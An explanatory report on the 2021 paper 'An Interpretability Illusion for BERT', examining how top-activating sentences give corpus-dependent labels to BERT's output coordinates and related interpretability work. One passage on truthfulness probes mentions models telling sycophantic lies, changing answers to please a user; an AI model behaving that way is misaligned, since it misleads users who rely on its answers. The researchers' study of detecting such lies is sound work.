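# "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" (2021) and what it shows about claims that a neuron encodes a concept

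## What the 2021 experiment did and found

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), a team at Google, studied the numbers that BERT computes for a sentence. Within one collection of text, the sentences with the highest values for one of these numbers all had something obvious in common, but in a different collection the highest-scoring sentences had something else in common. A researcher who looked at only one collection could easily conclude, wrongly, that the number stands for a single, simple concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same thing when they replaced the single numbers with random mixtures of all of them.

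### From a sentence to 768 numbers

The experiment used BERT-base uncased, which ignores capitalization. The base model has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token gets a list of 768 numbers. Every layer then updates each token's list using the other tokens' lists, so by the last layer the numbers for a word also reflect the words around it.

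Google trained BERT to guess blanked-out words and to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. The training text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words).

In front of every input BERT's software places one extra token that matches no word, the classification token. Its list of numbers at the last layer serves as a summary of the whole input when someone fine-tunes BERT, that is, trains it further for a particular job such as sorting reviews into good and bad. This is the list that the 2021 experiment examined, though without any fine-tuning. It turns a sentence s into a vector:

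h(s) = (h₁(s), h₂(s), …, h₇₆₈(s))

Each of the 768 positions is a coordinate, and its value for a given sentence is its activation. The 2021 paper calls these coordinates "neurons", although the word usually refers to different units inside BERT's layers.

A researcher can also score sentences on a mixture of coordinates. Choose 768 weights v₁ to v₇₆₈, and the score of a sentence is

v₁h₁(s) + v₂h₂(s) + … + v₇₆₈h₇₆₈(s)

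The weights define a direction in the 768-dimensional space, and the score measures how far along that direction the sentence lies. A single coordinate is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other 767 are 0. So anything one can do with a coordinate, such as ranking a hundred thousand sentences by it, works the same way with any other direction.

### Why researchers read the top of the list

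Training sets the model's parameters automatically, so nobody decides in advance what coordinate 40 or coordinate 500 will respond to, and the trained model comes with no labels for them. An easy way to guess a coordinate's label is to run a large corpus, a collection of text, through the model, sort the sentences by how strongly they activate that coordinate, and read the few at the top. If these top-activating examples share a theme, the theme becomes the label.

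The practice came to language from the study of image networks, where researchers collected the images that most excited a unit and had people name what the images shared. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, applied it to networks trained to translate or classify text, and their examples show why it is attractive. The top sentences for their unit 108 concern legal protection, rights under law and a legislative proposal. Those for unit 711 are full of "should", "would" and "not". It is hard to read either list without forming a view of what the unit does. (The list for unit 108 also contains a sentence about safe animal feed, with no legal word in it, which is easy to pass over once the label has settled.)

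Na and colleagues went beyond reading each unit's top sentences. They fed the unit artificial sentences, each made of one candidate word or phrase repeated, and kept the candidates that produced the highest activation. But the candidates came from the top sentences, which came from the network's training text, so the resulting labels had been tested on only one corpus.

Researchers studying image networks already knew that examples drawn from a dataset can mislead. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article, recommends generating artificial images that activate a unit, because this separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it in the dataset. If every photograph of a dog in a dataset also shows grass, researchers can't tell from the photographs alone whether a unit responds to dogs or to grass. The 2021 paper tested for a similar problem in text by keeping the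 model fixed and changing the dataset.

### Neuron 221

The paper's main example is coordinate 221, which it calls "neuron 221". Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest activations on this coordinate were about the meaning of songs. A researcher who looked only at Quora could have given the coordinate a simple label, and reading further down the same list would not have tested that label on other kinds of text.

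Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for coordinate 221 described historical events with dates. Among sentences from novels, they followed a third pattern. The model and the coordinate were the same in all three cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks store concepts, describes the three readings as confident but mutually incompatible.

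The label was useful because readers could use it to predict which sentences would rank highest. A broader concept might cover both song meanings and dated events, but one broad enough to cover all three lists would make that prediction difficult for any of them.

### The annotation study

A single striking coordinate could be a lucky find, so the researchers set up a more systematic comparison. They used four corpora:

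- QQP, a dataset of Quora questions, with 164,246 sentences
- QNLI, a dataset of questions and Wikipedia passages, with 58,645 sentences
- Wikipedia, with 203,736 sentences
- BookCorpus, a collection of novels, with 198,085 sentences

The researchers took the ten sentences with the highest activations for a given coordinate and corpus, or about one sentence in 6,000 for QNLI and one in 20,000 for Wikipedia. They did the same for directions picked at random. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random, to see how often people find a pattern in sentences that weren't ranked by activation.

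Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. In the main result, a set counts as patterned only if both annotators saw a pattern. The paper gives no margins of error, so the intervals in the last column were calculated for this report from the paper's counts, using Wilson's method, a standard method for proportions in small samples.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Share | 95% interval (calculated here) |
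|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a single coordinate | 25 | 20 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 | 82% | 66% to 91% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 14% | 5% to 31% |

The gap between the last row and the other two is far too large to be due to chance in a small sample. Top-activating sentences do resemble one another, and the annotators were responding to something in the text.

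The annotators also saw patterns in random sentences fairly readily. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and both did in 4, so 19 of the 58 individual judgements were positive, or about one in three. Requiring both annotators to agree excluded 11 of those 15 sets, and a researcher who labels units alone has no such filter.

The paper counts an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four corpora. A coordinate that stood for the same concept in every corpus would have only one. The problem with coordinate 221 therefore seems to be typical of the coordinates in the study.

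### Why the random directions matter

The result for random directions matters at least as much to the argument as the more memorable findings about song questions and dated events.

Changing the corpus alone would not have ruled out that coordinate 221 is a meaningful part of BERT that detects questions about songs, dated events, and something in novels. In that case, the researcher's error would have been to stop at the first of these, and the remedy would be to collect more corpora and write longer labels.

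The random directions are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 coordinates, and neither the model's training nor a researcher singled them out. Yet annotators found a clear theme in the top sentences for 82% of them, compared with 80% of the real coordinates. A clear theme is therefore no evidence that BERT has a coordinate dedicated to that theme. Even a label that held on all four corpora would not establish that its coordinate is a unit of meaning in the model. The change of corpus shows a separate problem, which is that a label that fits one corpus may not fit another.

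Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already tried such a control on image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared the images that most strongly activated single units in a high layer with the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. With handwritten digits, for example, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting what the layer represents. They also remarked that this kind of inspection covers a particular subset of inputs and does not explain the network's behaviour on the rest. The 2021 paper later showed something close to this by changing the corpus. However, the 2013 comparison relied on looking at rows of pictures and did not count anything.

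Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did count, in *Network Dissection*, and got the opposite result. They took a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise places. They compared the region of each image that activated a unit most strongly with regions that people had marked as lamp, wheel, sky and so on, and called the unit a detector for a concept if the two overlapped enough. Then they rotated the layer at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards classifies images exactly as before. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so in that layer the original units matched more of the marked concepts than random mixtures of them did.

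These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the tests differ in strictness. *Network Dissection* requires a unit to match a concept from a fixed list, and to do so in the right part of the image, whereas the annotators in 2021 could accept any theme they noticed in ten sentences. A test that loose may find a theme in nearly every direction, and so fail to separate good directions from poor ones. The two studies also used different networks and different kinds of unit. *Feature Visualization* falls between the two results. It reports, from its authors' experience with image networks, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units.

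The 2021 study is too small to rule out a modest difference of that sort for BERT, though it gives no sign that coordinates have an advantage. The 95% interval for the gap between coordinates and random directions, calculated here from the counts in the table, runs from about 23 percentage points in favour of the random directions to about 18 points in favour of the coordinates.

### How many coordinates the numbers rest on

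The sample is probably smaller than it first appears. The paper's breakdown by corpus lists 5, 8, 6 and 6 sets, which add up to 25. This suggests that each of the 25 is one coordinate read on one corpus. If so, at most five coordinates can have been read on all four corpora, because one corpus supplied only five sets. Shi and colleagues describe the 80% as a result for 25 coordinates, and the headline figures can be read that way.

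The average of 2.5 patterns per coordinate also suggests that the 25 sets come from fewer than 25 coordinates, since a coordinate that annotators saw on only one corpus cannot show two or three patterns across corpora. If each set yields at most one pattern, 25 sets can supply an average of 2.5 patterns for at most ten coordinates. This too is an inference, and it assumes that the average comes from the same sets as the percentages. There is some doubt about that because the paper's records list 204 annotations by six people, while two judgements on each of the 87 sets would make 174.

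If the inference is right, the evidence that meanings shift between corpora comes from around ten of BERT's 768 coordinates, perhaps fewer. The intervals in the table would then be somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if the sets were independent, when several would share a coordinate. The contrast with random sentences is so large that it would still hold, but 2.5 would be a rough figure. A handful of clear cases is enough to show that a readable theme can be misleading, but it would take a larger study to estimate how often this happens or how many separate readings a typical coordinate has.

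### The scope of the experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one model at one token position, and they studied only the last layer in full. They also looked informally at layers 2 and 7, without the annotation that produced the figures above.

The choice of token position deserves more attention than it usually gets. In a footnote to the original description of BERT, Devlin and colleagues warn that the classification token's final vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested how well the closeness of two sentences' vectors tracked people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking. Averaged over seven datasets, the classification token's vector scored 29, while the average of BERT's output vectors for all the tokens scored 55. A much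 older method, which gives every word a fixed vector and averages those, scored 61.

The 2021 paper found muddled meanings in a vector that BERT's developers had already called unfit for the purpose, which somewhat weakens any general claim about BERT. The coordinates might have had clearer meanings with fine-tuning, or in the vectors of individual words, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. But this does little to defend labelling by top examples. The vector still produced themes on which two annotators agreed in 80% of the sets, and a researcher who saw only those themes would have had no warning that anything was wrong with it.

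Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the labels shift because of how sentences are arranged in BERT's embedding space, how narrow each corpus is, and how readily annotators see patterns. Unfamiliar text does not explain the shifts, since BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and three of the four corpora, all but the Quora questions, came from the same kinds of source.

The experiment also did not test whether BERT uses any of these directions. That would require changing the activation along a direction, leaving everything else alone, and measuring the effect on the model's output. Reading sentences cannot replace this test, however many corpora they come from, and Shi and colleagues accordingly treat the model's use of a direction as a separate, causal question. The paper's summary is that neurons that seem to encode a simple concept in fact encode "something far more complex", but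 the annotations show only that the simple label fails outside its corpus. This result is equally compatible with a complex concept that the model relies on and with a direction that has no role of its own and happens to line up with different themes in different collections of text.

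## Why one direction gives different readings on different texts

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons why a direction's label changes from one corpus to another. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, similar sentences cluster together within a region, and people find patterns easily. A toy model with two coordinates instead of 768 shows that the regions and clusters can produce the effect even without people's tendency to find patterns.

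### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a model turns every sentence into two numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Corpus A and corpus B each contain sentences on three topics, and all the sentences on a given topic lie close to one point.

| Corpus | Topic | Position | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Songs | (3, 0) | 3 | −1.8 |
| A | Maths | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
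| A | Jobs | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.8 |
| B | Dated events | (3, 10) | 3 | 6.2 |
| B | Geography | (1, 9) | 1 | 6.6 |
| B | Biology | (0, 11) | 0 | 8.8 |

The direction (1, 0) is the first coordinate. Sorting corpus A by it puts songs at the top of the list, and sorting corpus B by it puts dated events there. The direction (−0.6, 0.8) stands in for a random mixture, and its top texts are about maths in A and biology in B. All four lists are coherent, but neither direction encodes any of these topics. In any direction, some cluster extends furthest, and its texts take the top places.

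Pooling the two corpora would only partly help. Along (1, 0), songs and dated events tie for first place, so a pooled list of top sentences would contain both, and the coordinate would look polysemantic, as if it responded to two unrelated concepts. Along (−0.6, 0.8), every sentence in B outscores every sentence in A, so the pooled list would contain only biology, and readers would not learn that the same direction looks like "maths" in corpus A.

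### Separate regions for separate corpora

The first evidence that real corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space is a plot that Bolukbasi and colleagues made with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. The corpora appear in the plot as separate clusters. However, Coenen and Pearce, two members of the same team, warn in *Understanding UMAP* that the distances between clusters in a UMAP plot may mean nothing and that random noise can look clustered.

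A linear classifier, which scores each sentence along one direction and predicts its corpus from the score, could tell the corpora apart. This is firmer evidence than a two-dimensional plot because the classifier works on the original vectors. In the toy model, the second coordinate would separate the corpora, since every sentence in B scores at least 9 on it and no sentence in A scores above 1.

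Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, had found something similar without using source labels to form the clusters. They took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources (film subtitles, medical documents, EU law, software manuals and translations of the Koran) and had an algorithm sort BERT's vectors for them into five clusters. When they named each cluster after its most common source, 88% of the sentences were in a cluster with the right name, compared with 54% when they used averages of fixed word vectors. Many of the errors with BERT's vectors were reasonable, such as placing a subtitle about the International Criminal Court among the legal texts. However, Aharoni and Goldberg averaged the vectors of all the words instead of using the classification token, and their sources differ more sharply than some of the corpora in the 2021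 study, two of which draw on Wikipedia.

Separation cannot be the whole explanation, though. Adding the same vector to every sentence in a corpus would move the corpus to a new region, where a classifier could easily identify it. But every score along a given direction would change by the same amount, so the ranking, and therefore the label, would stay the same. In the toy model, corpus B gives different readings from corpus A because it has different topics at its edges, and it would do so even if the two corpora occupied the same region. The part of the paper's explanation that accounts for this is that each common corpus is a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

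Separation does explain why a researcher with one corpus sees no sign of the other readings. For each direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the ten highest activations in one corpus with the range in another. The ranges overlapped in 38% of the pairs. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the direction more strongly than any from the other.

Differences in corpus size could not produce a figure like that. If Wikipedia and QNLI, the largest and smallest of the four corpora, had the same spread of activations, Wikipedia would tend to have more extreme ones because it has more sentences. But its ten highest activations would all exceed QNLI's highest only about 8% of the time (calculated here from the corpus sizes, treating sentences as independent). For two corpora of equal size, the ranges would almost always overlap. So the corpora do differ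 along most directions, though either a difference in spread or a difference in position could separate the ranges.

The 38% is also a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. Where the ranges overlap, the corpora share scores at the far end of the direction, but their labels may still differ, as they do along (1, 0) in the toy model.

### Clusters at the far end

The second cause is meant to explain why the top-ten lists are coherent. BERT tends to give similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences form clusters. If one cluster extends farther along a direction than the others, most of the ten highest-scoring sentences will come from it. This would happen as readily with a random direction as with a coordinate, which fits the annotation results of about 80% for both.

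Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, looked at both ends of several directions and found a similar pattern. They used 6,507 sentences and the cased version of BERT, taking the classification token's vector after one further layer of processing. They chose the five directions along which the vectors varied most, rather than random ones. One end of the first direction held short noun phrases such as "High school career", and the other held mostly long sentences with rare names. The third had brief quotations like "With what?" at one end and first-person narrative at the other. If the third direction measured one concept, its low end should merely lack whatever its high end has, so two unrelated themes at opposite ends are easier to explain as two clusters.

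Nikolaev and Padó could not readily name a theme for three of the ten ends, so the sentences at the end of a direction do not always form a coherent cluster. The themes they did find usually concerned the form of the sentences, not their meaning. Sentences that are close together in BERT's space may often be similar in length, punctuation or type of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their version of the explanation with a locality score, which is meant to show whether a direction's top sentences come from one neighbourhood. The score uses dot products: to compare two sentences, multiply their vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. It then compares two histograms of these values. If the histograms have aᵢ and bᵢ entries in bin i, the score is

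L = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

L is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no occupied bin in common. For (2, 5, 3) and (0, 4, 6), the smaller entries in each bin are 0, 4 and 3, which sum to 7, and the larger ones are 2, 5 and 6, which sum to 13, so L = 7/13, or about 0.54. "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" treats a higher score as a sign of greater locality.

Directions in which annotators found a pattern had an average score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 for directions they judged meaningless. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the two groups did not differ (p = 0.0004). The evidence is weaker within individual corpora. Two of the four miss the usual threshold of 0.05, QNLI (p = 0.090) and Wikipedia (p = 0.064), though that could just reflect smaller samples. It is also unclear which directions count as meaningless in those two corpora, because the main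 annotation results include no direction in either that both annotators agreed was patternless. The locality test must therefore use a looser definition of "meaningless" or a different set of judgements.

The paper attributes the patterns *primarily* to local geometry, but the scores show only that patterned directions are more local on average, not how much of the effect locality accounts for. Both averages are close to the bottom of a scale from 0 to 1, and a small p-value doesn't measure how large a cause locality is. A more direct test would be to show annotators sets of ten sentences, each made up of a random sentence and its nine nearest neighbours. Closeness alone would be enough to explain the lists if annotators saw a pattern in about 80% of the sets, but if they saw one in 40%, something else about the far end of a direction would have to explain the rest.

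The locality score may also partly reflect a few coordinates that take such large values in BERT-like models that they dominate measures of similarity. A raw dot product gives these coordinates their full weight. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified coordinate 308 as one of them in BERT-base uncased, the model used in "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT". It is unusually large in most layers. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured how strongly the vectors in several language models point the same way, and found that removing just five coordinates eliminated most of this tendency. Repeating the locality test without such coordinates would show how much they affect the score.

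### Outliers

Perhaps the lists come from a few odd sentences that score highly along nearly every direction. A sentence with a very long vector can reach the top ten along many directions even if it aligns only weakly with each of them.

When Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this on the Quora questions, the most distant 1% of the sentences, about 1,600, supplied 48% of the top activations. Anyone who labels coordinates from top-activating examples is therefore drawing about half of those examples from 1% of the corpus. A label that fits those sentences may have little bearing on how the coordinate behaves for an ordinary question.

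The illusion persisted when the team left out these sentences, the outermost 1%, so it does not require the most extreme outliers. But the new top ten still come from the edge of what remains. Similarly, deleting the songs from corpus A in the toy model would change the label for (1, 0) from "songs" to "maths", and the new label would be just as coherent.

### How readily annotators see patterns

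The third cause is that the annotators differed in how many patterns they reported, from an average of 0.56 per direction to 1.6. Some of that difference may come from the sets each of them happened to read, but a nearly threefold range suggests that the count depends a good deal on the annotator. The average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate is uncertain for the same reason.

The annotators' readiness to see patterns explains less of the illusion than the geometry of the embedding space does. It cannot explain why they found patterns more often in top-activating sentences than in random ones, and it would not by itself make a coordinate suggest songs in one corpus and dated events in another. It matters later, when a researcher sees a theme in ten sentences and takes it for the meaning of the coordinate. Ten sentences from one cluster usually share a topic, a tone, a length and a grammatical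 form, and a reader could base a plausible label on any of these.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

A readable theme can come from a cluster, so finding one doesn't show that a direction in BERT stands for a concept. The paper distinguishes three cases in which a direction does stand for a concept.

A *global* concept has a direction along which sentences with more of the concept score higher, whatever text they come from. A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works within one corpus but not in others. A *local* concept has no direction, but the sentences that express it cluster together.

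Songs are a dataset-level concept in the toy model. Within corpus A, a high score along (1, 0) reliably picks them out, and in corpus B the same score picks out dated events. To get a local concept, add a cluster of recipes to corpus A at (2, 0), inside the triangle formed by the other three topics. Along any direction whatever, the score for recipes equals 60% of the score for songs plus 20% each of the scores for maths and jobs. An average of this kind can never exceed the highest of its parts, so recipes never come top. A researcher could read the top-activating examples for every direction in the plane and never discover that the model groups recipes together. (With 768 coordinates a cluster has many more ways to stick out, so the plane exaggerates how easily this happens.)

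Later research on truthfulness has found similar distinctions. Researchers train a probe, a direction chosen so that true and false statements score differently, and then test it on other material. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly point in different directions and transfer poorly, and concludes that there is no universal direction for truth. The paper uses "orthogonal" loosely, for cosine similarities below 0.5, which includes angles just over 60 degrees.

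Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, dispute the inference. In Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger and later model than BERT, their probes for ordinary kinds of truth were barely better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to please a user. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of material together did well on each. After removing the general directions from the model's vectors, they could still find others that worked for one kind of truth and hardly at all for the rest. So global and dataset-level directions for the same concept can coexist, and a direction that fails on new text does not prove that the concept has no global direction, because the researcher may have found a dataset-level one instead.

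### Words that follow a coordinate in every corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global directions in BERT by counting words. For a given coordinate and word, they checked whether the word became steadily more or less common as the activation rose. This method uses sentences from the whole range of activations, so it avoids the problem with reading only the top ten, and it needs no annotators.

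Depending on the corpus, 23% to 30% of the coordinate-word pairs showed such a steady trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. So of the pairs that showed a steady trend in any one corpus, between 6% and 8% also showed one in the other three.

The paper gives a chance rate of 1.7%, but that rate is for a single corpus, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the 1.9% as noise. It matches the rate you would get by dividing the sentences into five groups by activation. Five counts can fall in 120 different orders, two of which rise or fall all the way, and 2/120 is 1.7%. To pass in four corpora by chance, a pair would have to do this four times, and the odds against that are more than ten million to one.

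A stricter comparison uses the observed pass rate in each corpus. If passing in one corpus were independent of passing in the others, the share of pairs that pass in all four would be the product of the four rates, or about 0.5% (calculated here, not in the paper). The observed share is nearly four times that. This still isn't conclusive, because counts of common words are less noisy than counts of rare ones, so common words might pass in every corpus without following the same trend in each.

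The direction of the trends resolves that objection. According to the paper, 0.8% of all pairs rose in all four corpora and 0.8% fell in all four. The other pairs that passed everywhere, about 0.3% of the total, presumably rose in some corpora and fell in others. If each corpus had its own unrelated trend, only one in eight of the pairs that passed everywhere would agree in direction, but about five in six did (also calculated here). Some coordinates are therefore related to some words in a way that carries over from questions to encyclopaedia articles to novels.

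It is less certain that the words themselves matter, because sentence length could explain part of the effect. Longer sentences tend to contain more of every common word, such as "the" and "of". If a coordinate rose with sentence length, the counts of all these words would rise with it in every corpus, and that one relationship would produce dozens of successful pairs.

BERT's vectors carry some information about length. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained a simple model to estimate a sentence's length from BERT-base's vectors. At the last layer, its rounded estimates were right 44% of the time when it used the average of the word vectors, and about 25% of the time when it used the classification token. Much of the information has therefore faded by the layer that the 2021 study examined,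 but some remains. One of the main directions that Nikolaev and Padó examined had a correlation of 0.57 with sentence length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) also found a link with length in two newer models, where longer comments lie closer to the average direction of the whole corpus, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.60.

Dividing each word count by the length of the sentence would remove most of this effect. Checking whether the words whose counts rise along a given coordinate include ones that have nothing in common except being frequent would also help. If length explained most of the 1.9%, BERT would still have global directions in the paper's sense, but they would track sentence length, and a researcher could learn very little from them about what a sentence means.

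## How the finding bears on neurons inside later models

The units in the 2021 experiment were coordinates of BERT's output vector. Most later research on "neurons" concerns units inside a transformer's layers, so the experiment's results may not hold for them. This matters most for the finding that random directions looked as meaningful as coordinates. There is a mathematical reason to expect this of an output vector, but it does not apply to neurons inside a layer.

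### Why some axes are special

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which processes each token separately. In BERT-base, the MLP multiplies a token's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768. The 3,072 units in the middle are the MLP neurons. The layer adds the MLP's output to the token's vector and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the 2021 experiment examined its final state.

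*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains why the nonlinear function matters. Suppose a network only multiplies a vector h by matrices. An engineer could replace h with Mh, for any invertible matrix M, and replace each matrix W that multiplies h with WM⁻¹. Since WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, the network would give the same output, although the vector's coordinates would have different values. The computation works equally well with any set of axes, so the vector has no *privileged basis*.

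Rotating the axes changes what a network computes when a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, you get (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). MLP neurons therefore have a privileged basis, while the residual stream in principle does not.

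If the axes of BERT's output are arbitrary, its coordinates are effectively random directions, which would explain why annotators found themes in coordinates and random directions about equally often. The same result for MLP neurons would be more surprising but still possible, because a privileged basis makes it plausible that concepts line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The two earlier comparisons on image networks, whose units each apply a nonlinear function, gave conflicting results on whether concepts line up with individual units.

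### How arbitrary the coordinates are in practice

The coordinates of a trained residual stream are not completely interchangeable. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. At a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large signal should spread across all the coordinates. The extreme values did disappear when the researchers rotated the vectors at random.

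They ruled out two possible causes, the model's normalization step and rounding errors, and tentatively concluded that the cause was Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Adam scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, so its adjustments depend on the choice of axes even when the model's computation does not. A post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and then undoes the rotation. Plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

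Later results support the diagnosis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the outliers almost vanish when Adam does its scaling along rotated axes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) found that two rotationally equivalent transformers diverge from the first step of training under Adam.

Google trained BERT with Adam too, and BERT also has outlier coordinates, such as 308. So the theory does not strictly imply that BERT's coordinates and random directions are equally meaningful. But a coordinate can take large values without representing a concept, and only about 2% to 5% of the coordinates in Anthropic's model were affected. If BERT is similar, a random sample of 25 coordinates would contain about one affected coordinate at most.

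### Knowledge neurons

Some early readers saw a tension between the 2021 paper and *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, in which Dai and colleagues reported neurons in BERT that express particular facts. A commenter on an online forum in 2021 thought the papers gave different impressions but did not contradict each other. The commenter thought the most plausible explanation was that knowledge neurons are more specialised than the average neuron, and are perhaps examples of the global directions for which the 2021 paper found tentative evidence. The commenter also suggested that the difference might arise because Dai and colleagues used sentences that isolate one relation at a time, linked neurons to concepts in a different way, or studied different layers.

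The papers also studied different units. Knowledge neurons are MLP neurons, of which BERT-base has nearly 37,000 across its 12 layers. Dai and colleagues searched these for the ones that contributed most to the model's answer about a given fact, whereas the 2021 study sampled coordinates at random. A search can find a few specialised neurons even if a typical neuron has no simple meaning. The commenter's favourite explanation may still be right, and one test would be to check whether the top-activating examples of knowledge neurons keep the same theme across several corpora.

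*Softmax Linear Units* cites the 2021 paper as a warning that MLP neurons can misleadingly appear interpretable, although that paper's experiment did not examine any MLP neurons.

### Reading MLP neurons

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to design a transformer whose MLP neurons would line up better with concepts. They replaced the usual nonlinear function with one they called SoLU:

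SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. It therefore weakens a concept spread thinly over many neurons but largely preserves one that activates a single neuron strongly, which should make the model more likely to develop separate neurons for separate concepts.

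To see whether this worked, members of the team spent one or two minutes per neuron reading passages that strongly activated it, typically 20. They called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They tested 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. In the models with 1 to 40 layers, they judged about 35% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance.

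The gap between the 35% and BERT's 80% doesn't show that MLP neurons are harder to read than output coordinates, because a pattern in the BERT study needed to cover only three of the ten sentences. The average pattern covered 6.8 sentences for coordinates and 6.9 for random directions, so many would have failed a test that required eight. The results also depend on the annotator. One of the SoLU annotators passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%.

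The SoLU study also can't show whether MLP neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, because it compared neurons only with other neurons. It did not compare corpora either. The study therefore leaves open whether an MLP neuron's label would pass the two tests that the labels of BERT's coordinates failed.

For a few neurons, researchers had better evidence than a list of passages. In a one-layer model, each MLP neuron affects the output almost directly, so researchers can calculate from the weights which next tokens it makes more likely. One neuron appeared to respond to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Its weights made fragments of random mixed-case text more likely and common English words less likely, as expected if the label were right. The weights don't change with the corpus a researcher reads, so a peculiarity of that corpus could not have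 produced the match.

### Below the top of the list

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper, saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Top-activating examples show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active. They had hoped that neurons with one clear meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least for models designed to have clear top examples.

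In the SoLU models, a neuron can seem to respond to one concept while its weak activations come from unrelated text. SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a normalization step after it, which scales a vector back up if all its numbers are small. But this step also restores the thinly spread concepts that SoLU had suppressed. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalization step, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. Although the sorting was informal and not blinded, the effect was large.

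A researcher who tested a label on several corpora would still miss this problem if they read only the top ten sentences from each. The neuron could show the same theme at the top of every list but respond to other things at lower activations, which are far more common. The SoLU annotators also did not see passages that fitted the rule but left the neuron inactive, unless these were in the same snippet as text that activated it. So a neuron labelled "music" might respond to only some mentions of music. Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked automatically written labels for both kinds of error in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates.

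### Whether polysemanticity explains the illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, attribute the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity". A polysemantic neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, such as cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The 2021 paper instead explains the result by the corpora, the clusters and the annotators.

Bolukbasi and colleagues considered directions that line up with several concepts, but they expected these to have a different effect from the illusion. If a direction combined ten concepts, its top ten sentences might include one example of each, and a reader would see no pattern. Polysemanticity alone predicts muddled lists, but the lists for coordinate 221 showed a clear pattern in each corpus, and that pattern changed between corpora.

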